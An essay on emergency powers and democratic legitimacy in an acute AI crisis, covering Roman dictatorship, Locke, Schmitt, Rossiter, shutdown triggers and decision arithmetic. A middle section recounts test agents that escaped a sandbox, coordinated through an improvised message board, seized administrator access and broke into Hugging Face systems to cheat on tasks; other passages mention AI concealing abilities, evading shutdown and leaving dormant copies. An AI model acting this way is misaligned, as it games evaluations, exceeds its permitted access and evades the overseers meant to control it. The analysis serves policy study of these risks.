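# Emergency powers and democratic legitimacy in an acute AI crisis

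## Emergency powers and what an AI emergency could look like

An emergency power lets officials act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. Most democracies reserve such powers for war, natural disaster and epidemic. Many require a formal declaration of a state of emergency before anyone may use them. In the past few years, researchers and some governments have also begun to plan for an acute AI emergency, a sudden event in which an AI system, or its theft or misuse, threatens grave harm within hours to weeks. Slower problems, such as mass unemployment or a gradual loss of human skills, may matter more, but they raise a different problem because they leave time for a legislature to meet.

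Ordinary democratic procedure is slow partly by design. Legislatures debate bills in public before voting, which gives opponents a chance to find mistakes. Elections let voters remove a government. Courts hear complaints against officials and can stop those who exceed their authority. Rights to speak, publish, assemble and get a hearing before a judge protect individuals, and they also help voters and judges learn what the government has done, which elections and courts need to work properly. Decisions made this way have democratic legitimacy. Even people who voted the other way have reason to accept them, because their representatives authorized them and the people can still reverse them. Emergency powers save time by suspending parts of this process, but they also suspend the protections those parts provide.

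### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an office for emergencies, the dictatorship, and writers on emergency powers have gone back to it ever since. Two consuls, elected each year by the citizens, normally led the Republic. In a crisis they could not handle, one consul would name a dictator, usually on the advice of the Senate, and assign him a task, such as beating back an invasion, settling a revolt, or holding the annual elections when neither consul could. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but the others kept their posts, and he needed the Senate's consent to draw money from the treasury.

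By tradition, a Roman dictator served for at most six months. In the most famous case, Livy tells how Cincinnatus defeated the Aequi, a neighboring people, and resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month term. Mark Wilson's history of the office, *Dictator*, counts at least 85 uses across three centuries. The six-month cap is doubtful, however. A review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, *Dictator* (2022), summarizes his argument that some dictators stayed longer and that the working rule was to resign once the task was complete. Of 66 known cases, only one dictator tried to hold on past his mandate. That record is remarkable, even with the caveat that Roman historians wrote about the early dictators centuries later and tended to hold them up as examples.

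Later writers usually start from the argument Niccolò Machiavelli made in his *Discourses on Livy*, in the chapter *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*. He argued that a republic's ordinary institutions work slowly because each magistrate needs the agreement of others. If the law provides nothing for a sudden danger, the republic must break its own rules or perish, and people who break the law for good ends teach others to break it for bad ones. He also thought the Romans had limited the dictator's power well. A dictator could choose his own measures and punish without appeal, but he could not take away the privileges of the Senate or the people, or change the constitution.

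The obvious objection is that Caesar ruled as dictator and the Republic did not survive him. Machiavelli answered that Caesar's power came from military commands that had gone on too long, and that Caesar would have found another title if this one had not existed. Machiavelli has a point, since Sulla and then Caesar revived the office after more than a century of disuse, and both had armies behind them. Wilson explains the good behavior of earlier dictators partly by their isolation, because they had no loyal army and faced the whole community alone. If that is right, the conditions around the office kept it safe as much as its rules did, and a country that copied only the rules might get a worse result.

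### Four meanings of "suspending democracy"

People who argue about suspending democracy in a crisis often have quite different acts in mind, so it helps to rank those acts from mildest to most severe.

1. Acting quickly under existing law. The legislature created the power earlier, and officials use it without a new vote. The June 2026 order that shut down two models of the American AI developer Anthropic belongs here, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would add to the powers available on this step.
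2. Acting before the legislature votes. The executive moves first, on thin authority or none, and asks the legislature to approve or cancel the measure afterwards.
3. Suspending rights. The government bans gatherings, restricts what people may publish or detains them without the usual hearing, for a limited time.
4. Postponing elections. Officeholders stay on past the date when voters could have removed them.

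The order reflects how hard a mistake is to undo. If officials wrongly shut down a company's model under an existing statute, the company can sue, newspapers can object and the legislature can repeal the statute. A wrongly postponed election is harder to correct because voting is the main remedy against the government that postponed it.

The height of a step on the ladder is a poor guide to how much immediate harm it does. Officials who cut the electricity to a region under a valid law could kill people, while a month's delay to a local election might hurt nobody. A government can also skip steps, for example by postponing an election without interfering with the courts or the press. The Roman dictatorship sat mostly on the bottom step, because custom had defined the office long before any given crisis, and some dictators were appointed to make sure that elections took place.

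### Loss of control, stolen weights and attacks on infrastructure

Three kinds of AI emergency recur in the planning literature. All three mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. The paper separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many automated systems competing for electricity or money too fast for people to step in. For adversarial cases, it proposes measures that rise with the severity of the incident. The first are closer monitoring and isolating particular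 machines, followed by shutting down networks and data centers. The last is shutting down power grids, which means accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. Because the measures can be this drastic, planning for loss of control quickly turns into an argument about emergency powers.

An emergency could also begin with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The theft can be hard to notice because the developer's own model keeps working as before, and no order to the developer will switch off the stolen copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, warns that a theft would sharply reduce the government's options and might make a national security crisis unavoidable. Most of the useful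 work therefore has to be done before a theft. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to strengthen the security around weights and the techniques behind them.

The third case is an AI-driven attack on infrastructure such as power, hospitals or communications. Officials have already rehearsed such crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI-driven attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet.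 In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. Criminals could use stolen model weights to attack a power company, or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control could break in on its own. In the first hours, the company's engineers might see only that an intruder was working very fast.

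### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

Something close to that happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

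In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May 12, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking for it in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the exploit at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The company rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7.

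By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. They began looking for test answers on Hugging Face. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had left publicly exposed. On July 11 agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that serve its users. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of private data.

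Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe, not yet knowing that its own models were responsible. On July 19 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert about unusual account activity set off an investigation. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

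OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a mundane explanation for all this. It reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that set. The agents kept trying to cheat on problems that may have had no solution. Many already had the right answer but continued because they had misread how the test would be graded, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

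METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, independently checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their work. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's response. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own statements about those points, although OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

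The incident fell short of an acute AI emergency. OpenAI reports that it did not affect customers' data or services. It also did not meet the stricter definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, and it is the best evidence so far of how a worse event might unfold.

### How these emergencies differ from war, flood and epidemic

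*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Grouping them makes administrative sense, since they all require someone in charge and a way to move resources quickly. But emergency law developed in response to wars, floods and disease, and some of its assumptions would not fit an AI emergency well.

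People most often say that AI emergencies differ from others in their speed, but this difference may be overrated, since missiles and failing dams also leave very little time. Gruetzemacher does expect some losses of control to happen too fast for humans to decide how to respond, and for accidental ones he suggests automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. *AI Emergency Preparedness* allows the government days or weeks. An attack on infrastructure would probably come closest to the pace of war, while after a theft the damage might not begin until the thief used the model. In July the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI took eight days from their first command there to raise the alert that led to its investigation. OpenAI could have switched off its own test at any time during those eight days, and no law prevented it from doing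 so. A faster emergency power would not have helped officials who did not know there was anything to stop.

That makes visibility the harder problem. Everyone can see a flood or an invading army, and an epidemic shows up in hospitals, though late. The theft of an AI model may go unnoticed because the original stays in place. A blackout is obvious, but its cause may not be. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had identified its intruder as an autonomous AI system without knowing which model powered it. Even after the two companies had compared notes, it was still unclear what kind of event this was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood it mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies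 on hard tasks.

Governments would also depend on private firms more than they do in most emergencies. A state fights wars with its own army. In an epidemic or flood, it buys vaccines or sandbags from companies, but its own officials can usually count the sick or measure the river. The developer of a frontier model holds the weights and activity logs and can shut the model down. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff ever used the research model behind most of the July intrusion, and OpenAI and Hugging Face took the main steps to contain it. If a developer lost control of a model, officials would need the developer's help or the power to compel it. In an attack, they would need the same from utilities and cloud providers. If a model were stolen, the developer could explain it to officials but could not shut down the stolen copy.

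It may also be hard to tell when an AI emergency is over. Wars end with a surrender or a treaty, floodwater recedes, and an epidemic, the closest parallel, at least produces case counts that people can argue about. On July 19 a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to restore administrator access. OpenAI reported the whole family of research models shut down by July 23, then found one more saved version, which it shut down on July 29. In an adversarial loss of control, Gruetzemacher warns, a system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again when containment relaxes. The theft of a model's weights can't be undone either. RAND (2026), the American policy research institute, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Cincinnatus could go home on the sixteenth day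 because everyone could see that the Aequi had lost. An official holding emergency powers against a hidden or copied AI system might never have such clear evidence, so a duty to give up those powers "when the emergency ends" would constrain that official very little.

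## Whether an emergency can justify suspending democratic procedure

If officials may never have clear evidence that an AI emergency is over, they need a very good reason to take emergency powers. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than three centuries about what such a reason could be. They mostly disagree about how useful law remains to a government that has to act fast.

### Locke and Schmitt on the limits of rules

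The classic argument for letting rulers act without law comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, published in 1689. Locke wanted a legislature to make the laws, but he pointed out that legislatures are not always in session, have too many members to act quickly and cannot foresee everything. He concluded that the executive needs a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes against the law. In his example, someone who pulls down an innocent neighbor's house to stop a fire from spreading deserves thanks, though he might be punished under a strict reading of the law.

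Locke saw prerogative partly as a stopgap until the legislature could assemble. He saw two problems with it. People rarely object when a good ruler breaks the law for their benefit, and a worse successor can then cite those acts as precedents. And if the ruler and the people disagree about whether an act served the public good, no judge on earth can settle the matter. The people can only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant that they may resist. Much of the later writing on emergency powers is about finding a milder remedy than resistance.

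Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the situation in which normal rules no longer apply. He argued that no constitution can list every danger in advance, or everything a government might have to do about it, so somebody has to decide, and that person holds the real power in the state. His *Dictatorship* (1926) defined a dictatorship as state power freed from legal limits in order to overcome an abnormal situation, such as a war or civil unrest.

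Schmitt was right that any emergency law leaves something to judgment. A statute can require officials to act on an "imminent loss of control", but someone still has to look at strange network traffic and decide whether it is a sign of one. But that person doesn't have to make the final decision. A law can give a president the first decision, require the legislature to confirm it and let a court review it, so that nobody is sovereign in Schmitt's sense.

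### Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that a democracy could use dictatorial methods and remain a democracy. He studied ancient Rome, Germany between 1919 and 1933, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies had repeatedly survived war, rebellion and economic depression by temporarily giving their governments more power and their citizens fewer rights. He thought the only proper aim of such a regime was to end the crisis and restore normal conditions.

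Clinton Rossiter proposed eleven tests for emergency rule, which he called "constitutional dictatorship". Three apply at the start: the regime must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, someone other than the future "dictator" must decide to begin it, and the government must provide for its end. While it lasts, officials should have a legal basis for what they do, change no right or procedure more than the crisis demands, avoid permanent measures, and represent all citizens who support the constitution, if possible through a coalition. The regime must not outlast the crisis, and someone other than the dictator should decide when it ends. Afterwards, officials must answer for their actions, and the country should return as nearly as possible to the way it was before.

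Rossiter admitted that no real case met all eleven of his tests. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest constitutional dictator, had appointed himself. Rossiter also wanted to leave the American president's inherent emergency power untouched, which is hard to reconcile with his rule that nobody should declare his own emergency. His trust in presidents now looks less sound than his tests. He counted the forced removal of tens of thousands of American citizens of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the Pacific coast among the wartime measures that had seemed "necessary and proper." William Quirk, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, called their internment probably the country's greatest abuse of emergency power.

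Dictatorship can mean power within a narrow field as well as a single ruler's power over everything. Levinson and Balkin's 2010 article *Constitutional Dictatorship* defines it as a system that lets a person or institution issue and apply binding orders without timely legal checks. By that definition, an agency head who could close a data center immediately, months before a court hearing, would be a constitutional dictator within a narrow field.

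### Executive judgment and rehearsed rules

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) made the best-known modern argument for trusting the executive. *Terror in the Balance* argues that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess them. Posner and Vermeule reason that once a government has adopted every measure that improves both security and liberty, it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. In their view, an emergency raises the value of security, so a sensible government restricts liberty, then loosens the restrictions as the danger passes. They see no reason to expect judges, who usually know less about the threat, to strike a better balance.

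The argument depends on what kind of government does the balancing. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), which introduces the book, describes a "well-functioning" government as one that makes no systematic errors in its thinking, aims at the welfare of the whole population and is as willing to restore liberty as it was to restrict it. Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, a review of the book, lists the critics' objections that Posner and Vermeule try to answer: frightened officials panic, elected majorities make minorities bear the burden, and each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. The reviewer found the answers cogent but expected many readers to remain uneasy.

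The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that emergencies don't require suspending the law. Legislatures, ministers and judges can work together to design institutions suited to emergencies, such as tribunals whose members may examine secret evidence. He warns against "legal black holes", areas in which a statute frees officials from legal control. He is even more worried about "grey holes", where officials follow enough procedure to look lawful but too little to restrain them. On this view, a statute that let a minister take "all necessary measures" against an AI system, subject to review by a panel that never saw the evidence, would create a grey hole, because the panel could do little to restrain the minister.

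Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, questions the assumption that rules hinder people who must act quickly. His article *In Case of Emergency* (2009) compares counterterrorism with an emergency room, where doctors and nurses have very little time but follow strict protocols because people under pressure forget things. Skipping the blood-type check before a transfusion saves a few seconds but can kill the patient. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, adds that people can do much of their thinking beforehand. Someone who has practiced resuscitation doesn't have to work out the order of the steps when a stranger stops breathing. Scarry also discusses Swiss fallout shelters and agreements among Canadian communities to help one another in disasters.

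The July 2026 OpenAI incident gives this argument some support. A fixed rule that ended the test as soon as agents scanned the network, instead of leaving the decision to the on-call staff, might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But hospitals learned which protocols work from a huge number of patients, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI emergencies. Exercises can help officials prepare for the predictable parts of a crisis, such as whom to call and who may sign an order. Officials will still have to improvise some of the rest, and Posner and Vermeule's case for executive discretion is most convincing there.

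### Four premises of the case for suspension

Applied to an acute AI emergency, the argument for setting aside ordinary procedure has four premises:

1. The harm would be grave and irreversible.
2. The legislature would act too slowly to prevent it.
3. The executive would choose better measures than the ordinary process could produce in time.
4. The executive would give the powers back afterwards.

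Some AI emergencies would clearly satisfy the first premise. A long attack on hospitals and power stations would kill people, and the theft of a model's weights cannot be undone. Irreversibility is a good reason to act before all the evidence is available, but it supports only measures that could still prevent the harm, which rules out closing the developer's data center after a theft. A response such as a deliberate blackout can also do irreversible harm. The first premise therefore supports preparing powers under existing law, the bottom step of the ladder, but it does not establish who should hold them or how far they should go.

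The second premise holds for less time than people often assume. No legislature could have debated and voted as fast as OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, but in other scenarios officials would have days or weeks. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* grants that the American presidency is always in session and can act fast, but notes that the president can also summon Congress on "extraordinary occasions". A slow legislature justifies the second step, acting before a vote, only until members can meet. It gives almost no reason for the fourth step, postponing elections, because holding an election does not usually stop engineers from containing an AI system. Even Rossiter wanted elections on schedule unless the crisis made them impossible.

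In an AI emergency, a legislature's failure to prepare years earlier may cause more delay than its slowness on the day. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the computers, and if a company refused to cooperate, they would realistically have to go to court. Data centers also have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. A president who bypassed Congress would still have to deal with that backup power. Colgan and his coauthors criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

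The third premise requires the executive to do better in an emergency than the other branches would. The executive does have advantages in speed, secrecy and access to experts, but in an AI emergency the developer may hold most of the relevant information, so the president could start out nearly as ignorant as Congress. Officials may also have bad motives. A writer in The American Conservative argues against Posner and Vermeule that presidents have invented or manipulated emergencies for political advantage. His main example is the internment of Japanese Americans, which Francis Biddle, the attorney general at the time, went along with and regretted for the rest of his life. Congress and the Supreme Court went along with it too, as Posner and Vermeule could reply, but this shows only that the other branches can also fail, not that the executive would do better.

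The premise works best for limited technical orders on the first two steps, such as disconnecting a network or switching off a model, because engineers can usually see within hours whether such an order is working. The premise is much weaker for the third step, suspending rights. If a government bans public criticism of its response, it loses the people most likely to notice that it has misunderstood the event. A short ban on publishing stolen weights or working attack code is easier to defend, because it restricts the dangerous material and leaves people free to say that the government is wrong.

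The fourth premise has held up worst in practice. Locke worried about it, and Rossiter, who favored strong emergency government, wrote that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent change, always toward more state power. Recent American assessments raise the same concern. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin conclude that many emergency powers now give the executive almost unlimited discretion (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, describes an era of executive power that began on September 11 and has kept expanding (*The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, City Journal).

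Goitein (2025), however, found surprisingly little abuse of American national emergency statutes before 2019, apart from a law that presidents use mainly for economic sanctions (*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). These accounts can all be right, since broad powers may look harmless for decades because no president has wanted to exploit them. That restraint is a weak safeguard, and AI may increase the danger. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier growth in presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. If a president needed fewer people to carry out orders, fewer would be in a position to refuse.

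The more drastic the step, the more the argument depends on the fourth premise. Officials who had postponed an election, for example, would have to restore the procedure that could remove them from office. The four premises make a good case for fast action under existing law and a reasonable one for acting for a few days before a vote. They support suspending only a few narrowly defined rights, and postponing an election only where people physically cannot vote.

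### Consent in advance

A legislature can avoid part of the problem by passing a standing authority, an emergency power that lies dormant until a specified condition occurs. The official who uses it still acts quickly, but under a power the legislature has already granted. Because representatives have debated that power and can still repeal it, people have a reason to accept an order that nobody had time to put to a vote.

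Passing emergency laws before a crisis also lets legislators decide while they are calm. John Dean, a former White House lawyer, made this argument in *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002), nine months after September 11. He complained that Congress had rushed through the USA PATRIOT Act, a counterterrorism law, although members of both parties had earlier rejected most of its contents. He wanted Congress to rewrite the country's emergency laws before another attack made people too frightened and angry to choose well. Rossiter would have agreed with the aim, but he observed that democracies had rarely, if ever, created emergency powers except under the pressure of a crisis. He also warned that if too many such powers are always at hand, officials turn to them for every difficult problem, as they did in Weimar Germany.

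*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending a four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. The paper suggests filling in the first two phases with policies like those of some AI developers, who test models for dangerous capabilities before release and fix graded safety measures in advance. Such a plan could make a response faster and more predictable in any country, but it would have democratic legitimacy only if representatives whom voters can remove had approved it and could change it.

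Even then, legislators can consent only to what they can roughly imagine. A statute limited to stolen weights and systems that escape their operators may not cover the next emergency. If it covers "any serious threat from AI", legislators have agreed to whatever a future official thinks that means. Presidents and their lawyers tend to stretch old powers to fit new problems, sometimes for causes that many people support. In *Emergency Powers for Good*, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defended some uses of emergency powers beyond national security. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, accused them of excusing illegal acts whenever the purpose was attractive. Chachko and Linos replied in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their framework was restrictive and favored neither party.

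Legal scholars have proposed ways to handle emergencies nobody foresaw. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer, would let emergency powers continue only if each renewal won a larger majority of the legislature, so that consent does not rest on one early vote. Oren Gross would not have the statute cover truly unforeseen emergencies. Officials would instead break the law openly and then ask the public for approval.

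An executive people distrust is a harder problem. Legislators grant a power to an office without knowing who will hold it in ten years, so voters may find they have consented in advance to rule by someone they consider dangerous. Requiring a second official's signature and an expiry date can help, but only if the executive obeys the law. Legislators can also narrow the power so that it is less worth abusing. An ambitious president would gain far less from the authority to switch off a named model for a few days than from authority over all internet traffic.

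### War powers over AI companies

In the spring of 2023, soon after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* called for the president to use emergency powers on AI. The essay argues that companies will not stop voluntarily because they are chasing profits. It cites an estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI exterminates humanity, and points out that regulators would ground fleets of airliners over a risk that large. It urges the president to declare a national emergency and use his war powers to place government-paid, nonvoting directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. These directors could read every internal document about AI development and would report to the president, who would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire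 after a year unless the government renewed it on national security grounds.

One strength of the proposal is that a director with access to OpenAI's records in May 2026 might have learned that its agents had found a way onto the internet. But the most dangerous AI "may be years away" by the essay's own account, so Congress has plenty of time to require the same access by statute. The second premise therefore fails, and so does the case for acting without a vote, which depends on it.

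The New Republic essay's legal argument is also incomplete. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without approval from Congress, even during the Korean War. The essay replies that steel did not threaten the existence of the state, and that the directors would gather information without taking ownership. The point about ownership has some force, but the one about steel shows only that AI might be more dangerous. It doesn't address the Court's objection that Congress had not authorized the seizure. As Goitein notes, the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and Congress can use its own powers to limit those he does have.

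The essay goes further, suggesting that in a "true emergency" the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. Lincoln was facing an armed rebellion. A president who defied the Court to read company documents would have a far weaker excuse, and would also remove a body that could question whether the emergency was real. Only months earlier, *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*, also in The New Republic, took a much more cautious view, praising bills that would end a presidential emergency automatically after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it.

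In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute in October, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that growing fear of catastrophe from AI threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. The 2023 essay is a good example, since it called for an emergency declaration partly to work out when a pause might be needed. The concern extends beyond AI. In *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) reported that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch had recently complained in a speech that "everything is an emergency".

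The best reply to Frazier is that passing an emergency law is different from invoking one. Without a suitable law, officials in a crisis may use an old, broad statute written for another purpose, or act without any authority. Frazier has himself seen the value of preparation. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examined how state governments could continue after an AI emergency and encouraged research into which powers legislatures might need, and for how long. This reply works only if invoking the law requires evidence of a particular event. If officials could invoke it by citing a general fear of AI, the law would produce what Frazier warns about.

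## Deciding that an AI emergency exists

In the first hours of an AI emergency, officials would probably have some evidence of a particular event, but not enough to be sure. An emergency law therefore needs a trigger, a condition that must be met before anyone may use the power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a compliance blog, observes that the shutdown proposals California and Congress produced in November 2026 all depend on someone being able to recognize an imminent catastrophe, which is a lot to assume. Officials will shut down harmless systems and get used to governing by emergency if the trigger is too sensitive, and they will act too late if it is not sensitive enough.

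### Weighing the threat against the powers

A simple rule from decision theory helps to set the trigger. Acting is worthwhile when

p × (harm averted) > cost of acting + q × (harm from entrenchment)

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, and q is the chance that officials do not give their powers back. Entrenchment means that temporary emergency powers become lasting. The cost of acting is the damage the measure does even if officials later return every power, such as lost work at hospitals and businesses that relied on the model.

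The numbers in this example are imaginary. A developer reports signs that a model has escaped its control, and officials consider shutting down several data centers for a week. They think there is a 10 percent chance that the threat is real. If it is, the shutdown would avert $100 billion of harm, so its expected benefit is $10 billion. The shutdown would cost $4 billion, and emergency powers would do $50 billion of harm if they became permanent. Pricing deaths and lost freedoms in dollars is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Whether the expected benefit justifies the shutdown depends on q, the probability that the emergency powers become permanent.

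| Chance that officials keep the powers (q) | Expected cost of acting, including entrenchment | Lowest chance of a real threat that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 billion | 5% |
| 12% | $10 billion | 10% |
| 30% | $19 billion | 19% |

Officials should order the shutdown if q is 2 percent, but not if it is 30 percent. At 12 percent, the two choices are equally good. So the same evidence can justify a shutdown by a government that reliably gives up its powers, but not by one that tends to keep them. If expiry dates and court review lower q, they let a government act on weaker evidence, even though people usually think of them as limits on emergency action.

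The harm averted is easy to overstate, because a shutdown order may not work. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the electricity in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on computers the officials can identify. If there were a 50 percent chance that backup power or a hidden copy would keep the system running, the expected benefit in the example would fall to $5 billion. Even if q were 2 percent, the shutdown would only break even.

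The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait. Suppose engineers could determine within six hours whether the threat was real, and the delay would reduce the harm averted by a tenth. With q at 2 percent, acting at once gains $5 billion on average. Waiting gains $8.5 billion, because the government pays for a shutdown only if it needs one. If the delay would halve the harm averted, waiting gains only $4.5 billion and officials should act immediately. A good estimate of how fast the damage is growing may therefore be worth as much as a good estimate of p.

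The rule gives little guidance when somebody treats the harm as almost unlimited. If the threat is human extinction, even a tiny p seems to justify anything. But the permanent loss of democratic government would also be an enormous harm, so the calculation comes down to comparing two guesses. Reasoning from extinction is tempting because many people fear it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But p has to be the chance that a particular event is under way, judged from evidence such as network logs or missing files rather than from a general fear.

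### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a system checks for an AI emergency every day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An emergency begins on 10 of those days, and the system catches 9 of them. It also sounds a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 9,990 days, or about 100 times. Officials would receive about 109 alarms, and only 9, roughly 8 percent, would be real.

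In the earlier example, an 8 percent chance justified a week's shutdown when q was 2 percent but not when it was 12 percent. But a government that acted on all 109 alarms would also take the risk of entrenchment 109 times. If each use carried an independent 2 percent chance that officials would keep the powers, the chance of that happening at least once would be almost 90 percent.

A second check helps a lot. If it confirmed nine in ten of the real alarms and only one in ten of the false ones, about 18 alarms would be left, and about 45 percent of them would be real. The check would cause some delay and slightly raise the chance of missing a real emergency. It also has to be independent of the alarm. If both rely on logs from the same company, a gap in those logs can make both wrong.

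People who hear many false alarms also stop responding to alarms. The alert at OpenAI on June 27 was real, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

### Four kinds of trigger

Klaassen and Frazier complain that the shutdown proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Nobody can do the calculation above without those answers, because the harm a shutdown does depends on what it shuts off, and q depends heavily on who holds the power. Proposals for when a shutdown is justified mostly use one of four kinds of trigger, or a mixture.

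The most cautious kind of trigger requires measured harm. The AI Kill Switch Act's possible triggers include at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lieu. An ambitious official would find it hard to invent numbers like these because outsiders can check them. But waiting for such harm delays the response too long. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $100 million of damage, and stolen model weights do no visible harm until the thief uses them. After a blackout, investigators might also need weeks to show that an AI system had caused it.

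A trigger can instead be a model's behavior. The same bill lists attempts by an AI system to conceal its abilities or evade a shutdown. Such behavior could give warning before anyone gets hurt, but a developer who fears a shutdown can avoid running the tests that would reveal it, or interpret "evade" narrowly. Safety researchers also deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, so a careless definition would turn their ordinary work into a national emergency and give companies a reason to stop doing it. Computing power and revenue are easier to measure, but CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, objects that they are poor proxies for danger.

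Legislators could also require experts to certify the emergency. Experts can weigh evidence that legislators did not foresee, but they may be too slow. *AI Emergency Preparedness* warns that scientists may not agree on the basic risks, such as whether developers can control the goals of their systems, until an emergency is dangerously close. A panel judging a single incident would face an easier question, but its members would still disagree about those risks. The paper suggests settling some "red lines" beforehand, so that part of the argument takes place when there is more time. A legislature could also appoint the panel in advance and let a majority decide within hours.

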